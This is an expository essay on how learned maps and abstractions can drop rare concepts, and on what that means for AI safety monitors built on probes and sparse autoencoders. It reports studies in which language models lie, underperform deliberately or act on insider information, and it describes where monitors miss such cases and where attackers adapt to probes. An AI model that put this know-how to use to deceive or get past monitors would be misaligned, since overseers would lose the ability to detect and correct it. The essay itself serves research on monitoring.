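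Two maps that drop different flags often cannot be ranked. Neither the leak flag nor the shift flag is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on the decision. Having more bits of information does not always lead to better decisions either. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, an agent can earn 1 in two of three states by choosing the right action, but earns nothing in the third whatever it does. The agent earns 0.375 on average using a source with 0.66 bits of information about the state, and 0.5 using a source with 0.31 bits. Much of the information in the 0.66-bit source is about the third state, where the agent's choice makes no difference.

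### Guarantees that need the largest error

Research on *state abstraction*, in which a planner treats several states as one, has produced guarantees that hold for rare states too. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, study agents that collect rewards between 0 and 1 over many steps and discount each later step by a factor $\gamma$. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total discounted reward if the agent takes that action and then acts optimally. In one of their schemes, the planner merges two states only if their Q-values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. The best plan for the merged states then loses at most

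$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

from any starting state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10.

The value of $\varepsilon$ has to cover the worst pair of merged states. In the leak problem, staying silent is worth 10,000 less during a leak than at other times. This difference spans the full range of rewards, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 on the scale that Abel and colleagues use. The limit on the loss is then 200, but the loss can't exceed 10 anyway, so the limit guarantees nothing. It would be the same whether leaks occurred in half of all steps or in one step in a billion.

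Neural networks usually minimise an average instead, because nobody can measure the error in every state of a large problem. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, derive guarantees for both cases. They train a network to turn each state into a vector that predicts the reward and the next vector. Let $L$ be a weighted sum of the errors in these two predictions. If $L^{\infty}$ uses the largest errors over all states and actions, two states with the same vector differ in value by at most $2L^{\infty}/(1-\gamma)$. If $L^{\xi}$ uses the average errors over the states that the agent visits, the limit is

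$$\frac{L^{\xi}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{d(s_1)} + \frac{1}{d(s_2)}\right),$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$. For a leak state with a share of 0.1% and a sealed state with the rest, the bracket is about 1,001. The average error must therefore be about 500 times smaller than the largest error to give the same guarantee.

The guarantee from the average also applies only to the behaviour under which the average was measured. If the agent later acts in a way that causes more leaks, the guarantee no longer applies. Gelada and colleagues acknowledge that predicted values may be wrong in rarely visited states. They add that a model with limited capacity may do better not to describe every state precisely.

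Unlike de Blanc's formula, the DeepMDP loss includes the reward. Suppose the network merges the sealed and leaking states and predicts a penalty of zero for the merged state, and the agent never raises the alarm. The network's average error is then 10 per step, equal to the agent's average penalty from leaks. Training on the reward therefore makes the leak hard to overlook, provided that someone can score the training data against the goal. Many world models have other objectives. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) distinguishes six purposes for their internal states, each with its own rule for what to keep, and includes a warning that they are not interchangeable.

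### The safety argument and its premises

The concern about maps in AI safety combines five premises:

1. The concept is rare in the data to which researchers fit the map.
2. They score the map by an average or by a coarse task.
3. The map has limited capacity.
4. Nobody tests whether the map keeps the concept.
5. A monitor or a goal reads only the mapped version.

If all five premises hold, the system can fail on the cases that matter most while its score stays high. The premises make a lost distinction likely but not certain, because a map can keep a rare concept if the gap is large enough.

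Misbehaviour acquired through narrow fine-tuning, as in the ten models that Kassem and colleagues studied, is a good example of a rare distinction. Whether harmful intent is also rare depends on the data used to fit the map. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, studied 12 small language models. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts separated them with an average AUC of 0.982, while the direction along which harmless prompts varied most reached only 0.665. Keeping only that second direction reduces each activation to a single number, which is an extreme case, but it shows how a map fitted only to harmless text could lose harmful intent.

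A concept is no longer rare if the fitting data contain many examples of it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) reduced the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to the 100 directions of largest variance in a set of role-playing scenarios about deception. They then trained probes within those directions on three other datasets, which covered insider trading and deliberate underperformance. The probes reached AUCs between 0.869 and 0.950, so deception was still detectable after the reduction, even though the reduction used no labels. Deception might not be detectable within the 100 directions of largest variance in ordinary text.

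The same experiments support the premise about average scores. Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples to search for the directions that best transferred a role-play probe to reports about insider trading. About 15 directions raised the probe's AUC from 0.706 to 0.929. The same number chosen by variance did far worse, so explained variance was a poor guide to which directions a deception monitor needs. The premise fails if the score weights each error by how much harm it causes or reports the worst group separately.

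Limited capacity is typical of sparse dictionaries, but not of affine maps between layers of equal width. The argument also holds without limited capacity, as long as keeping the concept lowers the training loss too little to affect the result. In the earlier nodule example, a stitching layer with ample capacity could still lose the dangerous nodules because its training objective did not depend on them.

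Researchers now test for deception and harmful intent and have labelled examples of both, although a test for one kind of deception may miss another. The role-play probe had an AUC of only 0.606 on deliberate underperformance when it read the full activations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares probes for 16 kinds of deception. For only 8 kinds was the probe built for that kind among the three best at detecting it. Many probes detected several kinds well, so the kinds probably share part of their signal. The premise that nobody tests for a distinction is most plausible for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

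Some evidence also suggests that relying only on the mapped version is risky. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 language models in a game where lying about a secret role improved the chance of winning, and every model lied at least once. When the study examined such lies with sparse autoencoders, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive, so a monitor that relied on the labels would have missed most of the lies.

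The labels may be at fault rather than the dictionary. In a separate test with 149 prompts about insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues used unlabeled latents to separate answers that carried out the trade from refusals. Some of the latents that differed most were about securities regulation and trading, so they may have tracked the wording of the prompts rather than deception. The researchers describe all these results as preliminary.

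### Reading the original activations

A monitor can avoid the last premise by reading the model's own activations, an approach Blackwell's theorem also supports. The harmful-intent probes from Google DeepMind, for example, did better on original activations than on reconstructions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed monitors that Google has deployed in Gemini. The best probes performed as well as a language-model monitor at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and passing about 8% of cases on to the language model reduced errors further.

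These probes need labelled examples and can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until Kramár and colleagues changed the probes' design. Jailbreaks and long conversations remained difficult, and attackers who adapted to the probes still succeeded about as often. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that checking every token is feasible only if developers build the probe into the software that runs the model.

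A high AUC can also hide a poor monitor, because it averages over all possible thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught only 18.9% of the cases. The table shows what the leak problem would cost if the leak alarm had this detection rate, or one of two that Llorente-Saguer measured:

| Monitor | AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms | Cost per step in the leak problem |
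|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10.00 |
| Falsification probe | 0.979 | 18.9% | 8.62 |
| Safety classifier that reads text | 0.94 | 30% | 7.51 |
| Harmful-intent probe, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% | 2.57 |

The falsification probe and the harmful-intent probe have almost the same AUC, but one leaves more than three times the cost of the other. The tests differed, so the table does not rank real monitors. For example, *AgentDecept* counts false alarms per turn but detections per task.

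A monitor fitted to one version of a model may not work on the next. Llorente-Saguer fitted harmful-intent directions to base models and applied them to their instruction-tuned versions. In three of four model families, the AUC fell by at most 0.010. In Gemma 3 it fell to 0.922, and detection at a 1% false-alarm rate dropped from 75.1% to 17.5%. A direction fitted to the tuned model worked well, so developers can repair such a monitor if they have labelled cases to refit and test it after each update.

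Goals are harder to protect in this way. A monitor checks an input that the model has already processed, so the original activations exist. A planning agent has to evaluate situations that have not happened yet, using predictions from its world model. If that model represents sealed and leaking tanks as the same state, a probe cannot detect a leak in its predictions. A detector could report a leak once it occurred, but the agent still could not compare plans by how likely they are to cause one.

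Designers could instead define the goal over sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes designers want in the world, and the agent may manipulate the signal. Designers could also keep the old model running beside the new one and read the goal from it, but the agent would then judge its plans by a model it has already found to be wrong. In the tank example, someone would have to add the leak to the new model as a separate state before any translation of the goal could work.
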